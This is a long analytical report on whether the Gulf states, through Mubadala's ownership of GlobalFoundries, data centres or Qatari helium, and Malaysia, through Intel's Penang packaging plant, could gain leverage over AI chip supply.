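Mubadala has one vote per share, like everyone else, but with about 70% of the shares it wins any ordinary vote. GlobalFoundries' *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2025, describes an agreement that also lets the fund nominate a majority of the directors. As long as Mubadala owns at least 30% of the company, GlobalFoundries needs its consent to:

- issue new shares, with some exceptions
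- merge, or change the nature of the business
- make an acquisition or disposal of more than $300 million outside the ordinary course of business
- borrow more than $200 million, again with exceptions
- appoint or dismiss the chief executive, finance chief or chief legal officer

These are strong powers over the company's direction, and Mubadala's people have also worked inside the company. Tim Breen, the chief executive, was seconded from Mubadala and became a GlobalFoundries employee only in January 2025. Mubadala's right to consent to new shares suggests that it agreed to the US government taking a stake.

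The list does not cover customers or shipments, so to stop a delivery, Mubadala would have to act through the directors and executives it can replace.

Mubadala could more easily slow GlobalFoundries' growth. A new fab usually needs debt, new shares or both, so Mubadala could refuse to fund capacity that customers wanted. This matters for a coalition that expects to need more chips every year, but the effect would be slow, and others can provide the money instead, as GlobalFoundries' plans for New York show.

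In practice, Mubadala has had little influence over where fabs are built. In June 2025, GlobalFoundries (2025) announced a $16 billion investment plan for New York and Vermont. The same day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that if the UAE bought a significant number of AI chips, it would have to pay for American data centres with an equal number of chips, according to The National's *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries plans $16bn investment to expand US semiconductor manufacturing* (2025). American policy was drawing Gulf money to the United States, while the Gulf had little means of attracting fabs.

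### Two deals in October 2026

On 8 October, GlobalFoundries announced a five-year, $2 billion agreement to make silicon interposers, which some AI accelerators need, for TSMC. GlobalFoundries plans to make them at its existing plant in Malta, New York, which it expects to be the first American source of these parts. CNA's *GlobalFoundries to make key AI chip component for TSMC* reports that volume production should begin to ramp up in the first half of 2028.

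Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* describes GlobalFoundries as TSMC's subcontractor. Each interposer has to match the processor and memory positions and the power supply of a particular accelerator. GlobalFoundries therefore has to manufacture to TSMC's rules, and TSMC keeps the relationship with the chip designer. The agreement doesn't cover the harder work of bonding the chips to the interposer and testing the result.

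The deal also covers only one version of TSMC's packaging, CoWoS-S, which uses a single large silicon interposer. Nvidia's B200 uses CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges replace most of that silicon. GlobalFoundries may later make parts for CoWoS-L too, but for now the deal excludes the packaging used in the best-selling accelerators.

In the second deal, six days later, Japan agreed to provide up to $21 billion for as many as two new fabs in Malta, as part of the $550 billion it promised to invest in the United States in return for lower tariffs. CNA's *Japan to invest $21 billion in up to two GlobalFoundries chip factories* reports that the first should start production in 2029 and eventually process about 900,000 wafers a year, one and a half times the number planned for Dholera. The partners have until the end of 2028 to decide on the second.

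The US government and Japanese interests, not GlobalFoundries, will own these fabs. GlobalFoundries will build and run them for a fee and license its processes to them. It expects fees for at least 20 years, starting with $50 million in 2027. The first customers include Apple and the Japanese chipmaker Renesas, and Breen wants to give priority to American and Japanese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *Japan to invest up to $21 billion in two US chip factories* (2026). Nobody has announced AI accelerators among the products, and GlobalFoundries' most advanced process, at 12nm, would be a poor choice for them.

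Japan's terms are a second example of how little control a state's money can buy. Japan pays for everything, but President Trump chooses the projects. The two governments share the free cash flow equally until it reaches an agreed amount, and after that 90% goes to the United States.

In a separate agreement, the US government will take another 4% of GlobalFoundries, bringing its stake to about 7%. That is too small to outvote Mubadala, but the government hardly needs votes to influence the company.

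### Who could stop the interposers?

Suppose in 2029 Abu Dhabi quarrels with an AI chip coalition and wants GlobalFoundries to stop supplying TSMC. Mubadala would first have to persuade the board. The directors owe duties to the company as well as to the fund that nominated them, and breaking a $2 billion contract would harm the company. If they refused, Mubadala could replace them and then the chief executive. This might take weeks or months, giving TSMC time to stockpile supplies and go to court.

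GlobalFoundries' managers could stop production much faster, since they run the plant. But they would be giving up a contract they had competed for, and future customers would be warier of relying on them.

The US government could also act quickly. Its Commerce Department can require an export licence for a particular product by sending the company a letter, as it did in August 2022 to stop Nvidia selling its best AI chips to China. GlobalFoundries' interposers will probably have to go abroad for packaging at first. The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*, citing *The Register*, says that US plants for this kind of packaging are not due to open until 2028, for TSMC's partner Amkor, and 2029, for TSMC itself. Once the packaging moves to Arizona, export law could no longer stop the interposers from reaching the packaging plants, but it could still stop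 the finished accelerators from leaving the country.

Washington could probably keep the plant running too. In 2020 it used the Defense Production Act to make General Motors produce ventilators. The military also has a direct interest in GlobalFoundries, whose American fabs hold the Pentagon's highest accreditation for trusted suppliers, according to the defence publication Janes. GlobalFoundries (2020) announced that it would bring the Malta fab under American arms export rules, which restrict foreigners' access to military designs, so Mubadala could not simply send in its own engineers to take over.

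The US government also has power over foreign investors through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can block a foreign purchase that threatens national security or impose conditions on it. GlobalFoundries (2015) reported that CFIUS had cleared its purchase of IBM's chip business. CFIUS can normally reopen a cleared deal only if the buyer misled it or broke a condition, so it has less power over Abu Dhabi's existing holdings than over its future purchases.

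The Dutch government took control of Nexperia from its Chinese owner in 2025, even though that owner held the whole company. China could retaliate through Nexperia's packaging plant in China. Abu Dhabi has no such plant, and GlobalFoundries' fabs are in the United States, Germany and Singapore.

Abu Dhabi could also respond by withholding investment that Washington wants or by making trouble for American companies in the Emirates. These threats might well work, but they would work for any rich state with American companies on its territory, whether or not it owned a chipmaker.

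The same limits apply if Abu Dhabi joins a coalition. Abu Dhabi could promise that GlobalFoundries would not supply a government that broke the rules, and Mubadala's shareholder votes would make the promise more believable. The United States, Germany and Singapore could make the same promise about the fabs on their own territory and enforce it by law.

### Smaller stakes and foreign-investment review

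Other Gulf investors have bought much smaller stakes in chip companies. MGX, which Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 founded in 2024, lists semiconductors among its three investment areas. Its best-known deals are in data centres and AI developers such as OpenAI, and it doesn't seem to control a chipmaker. The Qatar Investment Authority bought about 5% of Kokusai Electric, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines, in 2023. It also joined a $275 million funding round for d-Matrix, an American designer of AI chips, in November 2025. Stakes like these can bring investors profits and information, but they are too small to let them redirect a company's shipments.

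CFIUS may intervene when a Gulf investor invests in an American designer of AI chips. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the US government had made Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its shares in the start-up Rain AI. Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, had to delay its stock-market listing in 2024 while CFIUS examined an investment by G42, then by far its largest customer. CFIUS cleared the deal after the companies converted G42's shares to non-voting shares.

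The more important a company is to AI, the less likely a Gulf fund is to gain real influence over it. Washington has been most willing to accept Gulf ownership of mature-node fabs, which are in the United States and make little that goes into AI accelerators. It let Abu Dhabi own all of GlobalFoundries but objected to much smaller stakes in companies that design AI chips.

### Chip plans inside the Gulf

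A state that wants to control production would do better with a plant at home. MEED's *Gulf chip ambitions focus on design over fabs* (October 2026) values the region's semiconductor projects at $833 million, or 0.05% of a global pipeline of $1.68 trillion. Tata's fab at Dholera costs about 13 times as much as the region's projects combined, and Micron's packaging plant at Sanand costs more than three times as much.

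The count can't include a large modern fab, because one alone would cost many billions of dollars. The Gulf's more ambitious chip projects must therefore still be just talks or general plans.

| Project | Aim | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC or Samsung fabs (UAE) | Advanced chips | Reported talks in 2024 and 2025; no announced project |
| Lockheed Martin and Tawazun (UAE) | Design and assembly of processors for defence | Agreement signed in May 2026 |
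| Alat (Saudi Arabia) | Electronics and industrial manufacturing, including semiconductors | Launched in February 2024; no large fab announced |
| National Semiconductor Hub (Saudi Arabia) | 50 chip-design companies by 2030 | Launched in June 2024 |

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that TSMC and Samsung had both discussed building chip factories in the UAE, with Mubadala in a central role and a possible cost of over $100 billion. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that TSMC was still considering an advanced fab there and had discussed it with American officials and MGX. The next month, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company had no plans for factories in the Middle East.

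Lockheed's project is much smaller but more definite. The American arms maker signed an agreement with Tawazun, the UAE's defence procurement council, to set up a plant for chiplets, small chips that work together in one package. Khaleej Times' *UAE pushes global defence-tech race with Lockheed chip pact* (2026) reports that the Emirati weapons maker Halcon will use the processors in targeting and guidance systems and that Khalifa University will host a research centre. The partners gave no cost, capacity or opening date.

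Joining chiplets can require some of the same skills as packaging an AI accelerator, so this plant could train people who might later do that work. But a weapons maker needs far fewer processors than a cloud company. Someone else would have to make the chiplets, and American arms-export rules would probably cover much of the technology.

Saudi Arabia has announced bigger plans. Alat, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, said at its launch that it would invest $100 billion by 2030. That sum also covers robots, appliances, medical equipment and several other industries, so it doesn't show how much will go to chips. The National Semiconductor Hub concentrates on training and on companies that design chips without making them. If it reaches its target, Saudi Arabia will have 50 new design companies that rely on fabs in other countries to make their chips.

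Starting with design is sensible, since it needs people and software rather than a $20 billion factory. It could also give a Gulf state something it fully owned. But a Saudi accelerator, like an Indian one, would need Korean memory and probably manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

### Could money and energy make up for the missing industry?

The Gulf states' clearest advantage is money. Mubadala manages $385 billion, so a fab like TSMC's in Arizona, which cost about $22 billion, would take up less than 6% of its portfolio. India's second chip programme could pay for only part of such a fab. Sovereign funds can also wait longer for a profit than most shareholders, and Abu Dhabi has waited 17 years for GlobalFoundries' first dividend. GlobalFoundries' decision to stop at 7nm suggests that this patience has limits, especially when the owner expects too few customers.

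Cheap energy is a smaller advantage for a fab than for a data centre. A fab that draws 100 megawatts all year would save about $26 million a year if the Gulf sold electricity for 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour than a rival location. If the fab cost $20 billion and its owner wrote that off over ten years, the saving would be just over 1% of the yearly write-off. Somewhat lower yields could easily cost the owner more than that.

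Water supply looks like a weak objection to building a fab in the desert, though it is often the first one raised. VerWey estimates that a fab needs five million gallons (about 19,000 cubic metres) a day. Abu Dhabi's Taweelah plant can desalinate over 900,000 cubic metres a day, so one fab would need about 2% of that. Even at $1 a cubic metre, the water would cost about $7 million a year. The fab would then have to purify it much further, as fabs everywhere do. An interruption to water or power is a bigger worry, because a Gulf fab would depend on desalination plants and a power grid within range of Iranian missiles.

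Finding and keeping skilled staff is a more serious obstacle. About 70% of GlobalFoundries' staff, or nearly 10,000 people, are engineers or technicians. The UAE could recruit abroad, as it does for most industries, and good salaries with no income tax would help. But a fab improves when the same people work on its problems for years, and foreign engineers on temporary visas may take that experience home or to whichever employer pays more. A new fab would also need toolmakers' technicians and chemical suppliers nearby. Taiwan built up that network over decades, and the UAE could pay to relocate only some of it.

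Even if a Gulf state solved all of these problems, it would need American consent. Advanced fabs depend on American machines and software, so Washington could stop the project before it produced anything. Washington would rather have new fabs at home, and it worries about chips or know-how reaching China. In May 2024 Alat's chief executive, Amit Midha, told Bloomberg that the company would divest from China if the United States asked it to. Washington may agree to a fab in return for security conditions, but each condition would give it another way to stop the plant later.

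TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from its announcement in May 2020 to volume production in late 2024, with TSMC's own engineers and strong government support. If a similar fab in the UAE were announced today and took as long, it would start volume production in mid-2031. The UAE would then have a valuable factory but little to withhold, because TSMC would own the process and could serve its customers from Taiwan or Arizona.

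### How much could Abu Dhabi withhold?

The Gulf states' own **share** of accelerator production is zero. GlobalFoundries' share of interposers can only be estimated, because the company hasn't published volumes or prices. The agreement is worth an average of $400 million a year. At $2,000 a wafer, which is between the 2020 prices of 90nm and 28nm wafers, that would buy 200,000 wafers a year, or 15% of the world's 2026 capacity for this type of packaging. Capacity should at least double before Malta reaches full output, which would cut the share to about 8%. The share would be smaller still if the wafers cost more than $2,000.

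TSMC and several other companies already make interposers, so a year seems a generous estimate of the **replacement time**. With three months of **stocks**, losing Malta's output would cut AI chip production by 0.08 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.06 years' worth, or about three weeks' worth. The loss would be larger if packagers everywhere were already running at full capacity. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC Taps GlobalFoundries In $2B AI Chip Deal* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that TSMC's packaging capacity will fall about 20% short of demand in 2026 and 10% short in 2027. If that trend continues, the shortage will be nearly over by the time Malta starts production.

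GlobalFoundries might become harder to replace in silicon photonics, which uses light instead of electricity to carry data between chips. AI data centres need ever faster links, and fewer companies can make these parts in volume. The company will move $955 million of earlier US subsidies into photonics, packaging and a related chip material. GlobalFoundries (2026) also said in July that it expected another $300 million from the US government for photonics research.

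That would raise the share and perhaps the replacement time, but Abu Dhabi would still lack the **power to withdraw**. The US government is paying for much of the research, and the fabs that receive the money are in New York and Vermont. If photonics made GlobalFoundries essential to AI, the United States would have even more reason to keep it running against its owner's wishes.

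## Do Gulf data centres and helium give leverage that chipmaking does not?

A Gulf government has far more control over a data centre on its own land than over a GlobalFoundries plant in New York, because it can send police to the data centre or cut off its electricity. Qatar also normally produces about 30% of the world's helium, which fabs can't do without.

Gulf data centres and helium both give some leverage, but less than the headline figures suggest. The data centres probably hold less than 2% of the world's AI computing capacity, and foreign suppliers can refuse them new chips. When war cut off Qatar's helium in 2026, chipmakers found other sources and no fab seems to have closed.

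### What is running and what is planned

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The campus is planned to have 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres, starting with Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion. G42, the Emirati AI company, is building the cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

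Stargate's first 200 megawatts (MW) are due by the end of 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes them as almost finished, but The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported in late October that progress was unclear. Capacity beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned.

Saudi Arabia's main data centre builder is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain already serves customers with Nvidia and AMD processors. Humain is also building a campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, with a planned capacity of 1.5 GW according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

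| | Running in late 2026 | Under construction | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres in the six Gulf states | 1,056 MW | More than 1,000 MW | – |
| All data centres in the UAE | 476 MW | 417 MW | – |
| UAE-US AI Campus | None confirmed | First 200 MW, due by the end of 2026 | 5 GW |
| Humain | Some; total unpublished | First 100 MW at Oxagon | 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 |

The regional and national figures come from an industry association's report, summarised in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*. They cover all data centres, including those for banks and websites, so AI uses only part of this power. The UAE's 417 MW can't include all of Stargate's first gigawatt, although reports often describe the whole gigawatt as under construction.

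Humain's targets, reported in EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), look very ambitious. To reach 1.7 GW in Saudi Arabia in 2027, the company would have to build more capacity in about a year than the entire Gulf has running now.

The Gulf's computing capacity is easier to compare with the world's in chips than in megawatts. Humain has ordered about 6,000 Nvidia B300 chips for 14 MW of capacity. At that density, Stargate's first 200 MW would hold about 86,000 chips, or roughly 215,000 H100 equivalents if each B300 counts as 2.5. Voronoi's figures imply that all chip designers shipped about 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. World capacity should reach nearly 60 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026 if it has kept growing at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 3.3-fold a year.

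On these rough figures, the first 200 MW would be about 0.4% of world capacity, an amount the world now adds in little more than a day. The full gigawatt would be about 2%. All 5 GW would be about 9% if they existed today, but a much smaller share by the time anyone could build them. Even if every data centre now running in the Gulf were filled with B300s, the region would have only about 2% of world capacity.

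### Who may have the chips

In November 2025, Washington let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the department doesn't seem to have published the detailed terms. "GB300" can mean one processor or a module with two. Either way, G42's allowance would not have filled Stargate's first 200 MW.

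A rule that took effect in July 2026 removed this limit for selected users in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can receive advanced AI chips without a licence.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
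| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | Other export rules on users and uses still apply |
| Everyone else | Yes | Can ask to join the approved list |

The approved companies can own and operate the chips themselves. But an exporter needs a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so an approved company can't simply buy chips for an unapproved one. An American export control officer in the UAE also works with the local authorities to look for smuggling.

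G42 and Core42 will have to reapply if they have not become American companies by the April deadline, which the rule sets at 6 April. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as 10 April. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a condition and didn't know what would satisfy it. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake, in which case the UAE would keep the buildings but lose control of the company that runs them.

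The rule doesn't cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still depends on licences. Washington also limits whom the hosts can serve. In November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The Chinese AI company Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia B300s as the rules tightened.

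Permission to buy chips does not mean they have been delivered. Humain's B300 and AMD systems are running, but neither Washington nor the companies seem to have published how many chips have arrived. Humain's latest order, for 14 MW of B300s, was due to start arriving in the last quarter of 2026, with another 70 MW of newer chips from mid-2027.

### What each side can do to the other

Once the chips are installed, the host country possesses them. The UAE could refuse to let inspectors in, cut the power or seize the machines. State-backed companies plan the country's power generation and transmission, so the government could probably shut down a cluster within hours.

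Keeping a seized cluster running is harder. Its former owner could delete its models and cut off cloud services, and Nvidia could stop providing software updates. Some suppliers may also be able to interfere from abroad. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, says in Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) that protection has to reach "every vendor with remote access" to a data centre's systems. But installed chips don't normally need the US government's permission to run, and a government with good engineers could probably keep many of them working.

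Washington could respond by blocking new chips and spare parts, but American companies would lose computing power. A quarrel over one data centre could also spread to the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has pledged to invest in the United States, and to the American bases in the UAE, which have become more important since the war with Iran began.

The host's position also weakens as its chips age. Suppose a site holds 1% of the world's AI computing capacity when it opens, and its host then seizes it. Deliveries stop, 5% of the working chips fail each year and the host can't repair them. If the rest of the world keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the site's share after *t* years is:

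*share = 1% × (0.95 ÷ 3.3)^t*

The last column shows the result if an AI agreement instead freezes world capacity and other states replace their failed chips. The failure rate is assumed, but changing it by a few points would barely change the third column.

| Years since seizure | Chips still working | Share if the world keeps growing | Share if world capacity is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
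| 1 | 95% | 0.29% | 0.95% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.08% | 0.90% |
| 3 | 86% | 0.02% | 0.86% |

If growth continues, the host loses about 70% of its share in the first year, nearly all of it because the host gets no new chips rather than because old ones break. To keep its 1%, the host would have to add more than twice its original computing power that year, and only the supplier could provide the chips. The old chips would still be useful for running existing models, but much less useful for competing at the frontier.

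A supplier can protect itself by delivering in stages. According to Al Bayan, Stargate's backers plan to add 250 MW each quarter after the first 200 MW. If the UAE seized the first 200 MW, it would give up the other 800 MW of the first phase. Once the last stage was delivered, it could seize the whole gigawatt and give up only later upgrades. A host is therefore most tempted to seize a cluster just after a large delivery, when the next one is far away.

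An agreement that froze capacity would remove most of the supplier's advantage. After three years, the host would still have 0.86% of the world's computing capacity, and nobody else could legally outgrow it. A coalition planning such a freeze would have good reason to settle inspection rights before it stopped shipping new chips.

The owners could also replace a Gulf site by building elsewhere. The National reports that American projects totalling about 2,300 GW are waiting for grid connections, often for years, which makes fast Emirati power valuable. But some builders avoid the wait by generating their own power. *83 дня вместо нескольких лет. SpaceX с рекордной скоростью построила огромный дата-центр* (2026) describes a site in Texas where SpaceX put up several large buildings in 83 days. The company plans to power them with its own 750 MW gas plant, equivalent to about 70% of the capacity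 of all the data centres now running in the Gulf.

### What happened when Qatar's helium stopped

Fabs use helium mainly to carry heat away from wafers. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quotes a physicist who says neon might work instead, at 10,000 times the price. At Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, 40–50% of the machines use helium, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*.

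Before the war, Qatar looked hard to replace as a helium supplier. In 2025, Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Helium is hard to stockpile because a tank of the liquid lasts only about 45 days before it boils off. Qatar could probably also withhold its helium and still sell its natural gas, since the helium is a by-product of the gas.

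War then stopped the supply without any decision by Qatar. The Strait of Hormuz effectively closed in February 2026, trapping about a third of the world's helium supply in the Gulf, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. In March, Iranian strikes damaged Ras Laffan, the gas complex where Qatar produces its helium. Qatar expects the complex to take at least three years to return to full operation, but hasn't said how badly the helium plants were damaged.

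Seven months after the strikes, the spot price of helium had tripled. Suppliers were drawing on reserves in underground salt caverns and rationing some customers. One supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half the helium the lab had used the year before, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*. The US government had sold its own helium reserve in 2024, so it could no longer draw on it.

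Chipmakers did much better. One of Polar's three suppliers restricted its deliveries, but the South Korean memory maker SK hynix said there was "almost no chance" it would be affected. Sophia Hayes, a chemistry professor, told Marketplace in November that she hadn't heard of any companies closing plants. Small cuts could have gone unreported, but a substantial loss at TSMC or SK hynix would have been hard to hide in such a tight market.

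The United States replaced much of the lost gas, and its helium exports have risen 70% since the war began. Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, found from customs data that by mid-July all three were each buying more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country. Buyers managed this even though China had temporarily banned exports.

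The lost-output formula would have predicted a loss of about ten weeks' worth of AI chip output, but the actual loss seems to have been close to zero. If TSMC's 90% of advanced wafer capacity were all in Taiwan, and 88% of it depended on Qatari helium, the share at risk would be 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.79. The United States took about four and a half months (0.375 years) to become the leading source of helium, and a full tank would have covered one and a half months (0.125 years). The predicted loss is therefore 0.79 × (0.375 − 0.125) = 0.20 years of output.

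The main reason is that fabs use only about a fifth of the world's helium. Without Qatar's 30%, the remaining supply was still three and a half times what fabs needed. Helium is also a small part of the cost of a chip, so chipmakers could pay triple the price and leave other buyers short. If fabs kept their full supply and nothing else changed, everyone else would have to cut their use by about 38%, a pattern that the University of Chicago's problems fit.

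Early purchases from elsewhere also kept stocks from running out. For AI chips, the true replacement time was therefore shorter than the time stocks could cover, so the formula gives a loss of zero. Taiwan's 88% figure described its past gas purchases and turned out to be a poor guide to where else it could buy.

The next shortage could be more serious. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, warns about chipmakers' new dependence on the United States, where one plant in Wyoming produces most of the country's helium. Marketplace puts Wyoming's share of world supply at 20%. If Wyoming's supply failed while Qatar's was still unavailable, half the world's helium would remain, which is two and a half times what fabs use. Fabs would probably still get enough eventually, but some could run short for weeks because helium has to be shipped long distances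 in special tanks.

Qatar therefore has less leverage over chipmakers than its market share suggests, and Asian buyers now have other suppliers. The United States, which would already be in any chip coalition, has gained the most leverage from the war.

### Will investors keep building in a war zone?

Gulf data centres became targets in March, when Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The company's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that purported to show its location, which is near an air base that hosts American troops.

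The threat has changed the Abu Dhabi plan. Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising it, and four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Some buildings may go underground, with air defences and backup power and cooling. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The first phase is expected to continue at its original site with extra protection.

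Spreading data centres across more sites would make a single attack less damaging, but each site would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. Large training runs also work best when the chips are close together. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, a few of which might be inside mountains.

War risk can cancel out the benefit of cheap electricity. Al Bayan puts the price for data centres in Abu Dhabi at about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a gigawatt running all year would cost about $610 million. A 1% yearly chance of losing a $30 billion cluster is an expected loss of $300 million a year, about half the electricity bill. Investors who think the risk is that high would need a very large discount on power to compensate.

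Some companies are still willing to build. An executive told El Colombiano that work at Stargate "never stopped", and customers have already reserved all the capacity that Khazna, the UAE's largest data-centre operator, has under construction. In October, the cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 MW at Oxagon from late 2027. An unnamed American customer is due to get another 50 MW from Humain, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

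These commitments are small compared with the gigawatts planned. Humain wants to rely less on its shareholders and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion for a data-centre fund. At Stargate's cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 83 MW, while reaching 3 GW would cost about $90 billion. Humain will therefore need many more investors willing to accept the risk of another attack.

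## Could Malaysia's packaging plants become hard to replace?

Malaysian plants have packaged chips for more than fifty years, and some are now moving towards AI accelerators. Intel has just started the first phase of a large advanced-packaging plant in Penang, and plans to spend about $2.7 billion on its machines and automation in 2027 and 2028. If Penang became Intel's main packaging site and handled a fifth of the world's accelerators, losing it could reduce the world's AI chip output by two to four months' worth. No plant in India or the Gulf is likely to matter as much. But to reach that scale, Intel would need far more orders than it has announced, and it would still own the plant and the technology.

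### What the 13% counts

Intel opened its first overseas assembly plant in Penang in 1972 for $1.6 million, according to SoyaCincau (2021), and many other foreign chipmakers followed. Officials now often say that Malaysia has 13% of the world market for assembly, test and packaging. SpaceDaily repeated the figure in December 2025, but the deputy prime minister was already using it in May 2023 (SemiMedia, *Malaysia aims to account for 15% of the global semiconductor market*, 2023), so it is probably an old estimate that people keep copying.

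It is also unclear what the 13% is a share of. Aussenwirtschaft Austria, the Austrian trade service, describes it as a share of outsourced capacity, which excludes plants that chipmakers run themselves. BCG's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) counts both kinds and appears to give Malaysia 7% in 2022, rising to 9% in 2032. The two figures are hard to reconcile. If contractors have half of the world's capacity, 13% of that half is 6.5% of the total, which would leave Malaysia with only about 1% of the in-house half. Yet Intel, Infineon and Texas Instruments all run their own large plants there.

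Either share is large enough for a disruption in Malaysia to cause trouble elsewhere. In August 2021, after COVID outbreaks had disrupted Malaysian chip plants, Ford had to stop building pickup trucks in Kansas City because it was short of a part. But both figures cover chips of every kind, and most of what Malaysia packages goes into cars, phones and industrial machines.

Malaysia also has five wafer fabs, according to the president of its semiconductor industry association in CNA's *Malaysia semiconductor industry weathers geopolitical tensions, eyes higher-value growth*. The number depends on whether LED plants count and whether Infineon's neighbouring buildings in Kulim are one fab or several. None of the well-known fabs makes AI processors or HBM. Infineon makes power chips, while SilTerra and X-FAB make mature-node chips for other companies. This is unlikely to change soon, since SEMI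 (2026), an industry association, expects only six of Asia's 64 new fabs by 2029 to be in Southeast Asia. So if Malaysia becomes hard to replace, it will have to be through packaging.

### Intel's five-year start in Penang

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Intel announces $7.1 billion of investment in Malaysia, with production in Penang due in 2024 |
| 2023 | Intel plans to quadruple its 3D packaging capacity by 2025, partly in Penang |
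| February 2025 | Malaysian press reports that the plant is on indefinite hold |
| December 2025 | Intel adds RM860 million (about $200 million); the building is 99% complete |
| December 2026 | First phase starts |
| January 2027 | Official opening (planned) |
| 2027–2028 | About $2.7 billion of machines and automation (planned) |

SoyaCincau and Nikkei Asia's *Intel to quadruple cutting-edge chip packaging capacity by 2025* describe the early plans. Intel then ran into financial trouble, and CRN Asia's *Intel's Malaysian packaging complex set for first-phase operations this year* (2026) describes a restructuring that put the project in doubt. TrendForce reports that the project was on hold until new funding restarted it. Chen (2026), in *Intel reassigns global fabs, eyes early 14A and EMIB-T AI wins*, reports that Intel restarted manufacturing sites around the world after the US government,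 SoftBank and Nvidia invested in it.

The "99% complete" figure described RM12 billion of infrastructure, or just under $3 billion, according to InvestPenang's *Intel CEO's Meeting with Penang Chief Minister* (2025). A year later the building was still nearly complete, and most of the machines had yet to arrive. On 4 December, 聯合新聞網's *英特爾檳城先進封裝廠啟動 兩年擬投27億美元裝機* reported that the first phase had started and that the $2.7 billion planned for equipment would add volume capacity for two packaging methods, EMIB and Foveros Direct. Intel doesn't seem to have said how much the first phase can produce.

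The plant will also test chips, pick out the good ones and prepare them for packaging, according to TrendForce's *Intel Ramps Up Advanced Packaging* (2026). Testing matters because a package with a dozen good chips and one bad one may be worthless.

If Intel installs the machines steadily until the end of 2028 and customers need some months to approve the results, the plant could reach full output in 2029 or 2030. Even with the pause, it would probably do so before Tata's fab at Dholera.

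### How EMIB joins chips side by side

EMIB stands for embedded multi-die interconnect bridge. The bridge is a small piece of silicon with very fine wiring. It does the same job as an interposer but uses much less silicon.

1. Intel makes the bridges in New Mexico.
2. A substrate maker builds a resin board in layers, sets the bridges into it just below the surface, and adds the last layers and metal contacts on top.
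3. A machine places the processors and HBM face down on the board, so that the edges of neighbouring chips sit over the same bridge.
4. Heat melts tiny solder bumps under the chips. Closely spaced bumps over the bridges carry data from chip to chip, and larger ones elsewhere connect the chips to the board.
5. Resin fills the gaps, and the finished package goes for testing.

A newer version, EMIB-T, has vertical channels through the bridge that bring power straight up to the chips. Intel (2026) says the latest HBM needs this.

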